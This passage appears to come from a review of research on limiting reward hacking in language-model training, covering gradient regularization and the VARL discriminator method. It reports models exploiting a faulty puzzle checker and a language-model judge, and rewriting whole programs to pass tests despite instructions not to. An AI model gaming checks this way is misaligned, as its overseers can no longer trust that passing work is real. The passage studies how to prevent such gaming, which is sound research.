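Staying close to a base model is not always the most effective way to limit reward hacking. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that gradient regularization did better than a KL penalty across several language-model tasks. The technique steers training towards solutions where small changes to the model have little effect on the objective, because reward models tend to be more accurate there. It also prevented a model from exploiting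 a language-model judge on mathematics problems.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, provide the most direct evidence that matching human examples can limit reward hacking. Their method, VARL, trains a discriminator to tell a model's outputs from human ones. If an output passes an automatic check, its reward is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a person produced it. Otherwise, its reward is zero. If people use some trick in 1 per cent of their answers and the model uses it in 50 per cent, an ideal discriminator gives the trick a score of 0.01/(0.01 + 0.5) ≈ 0.02, so the model gets little reward for using it even when the output passes the check.

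In a test on number puzzles with a deliberately faulty checker, reinforcement learning on the checker alone ended in reward hacking. With VARL, the share of puzzles the model really solved rose from 20 to 60 per cent, and there was very little hacking.

On a second task, fixing bugs in short programs, the tests were sound but did not check whether the changes were small, which programmers care about. Training on the tests alone taught the model to rewrite whole programs, despite instructions not to. VARL raised the success rate from 50 to 65 per cent while keeping the changes about as small as those people make. Training on the discriminator alone also kept the changes small but did not improve accuracy, so the examples could not replace the reward.

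Unlike ordinary KL-penalised training, VARL uses the human examples throughout training and keeps updating its discriminator on the model's new outputs. A trick that becomes common can therefore lose its reward even if the base model already used it. Damani and colleagues describe the puzzle test as simple. In some tasks the discriminator receives only selected features of an output, so it cannot detect a trick that leaves those features unchanged. Training also doesn't teach it to penalise a trick that people use as often as the model does.
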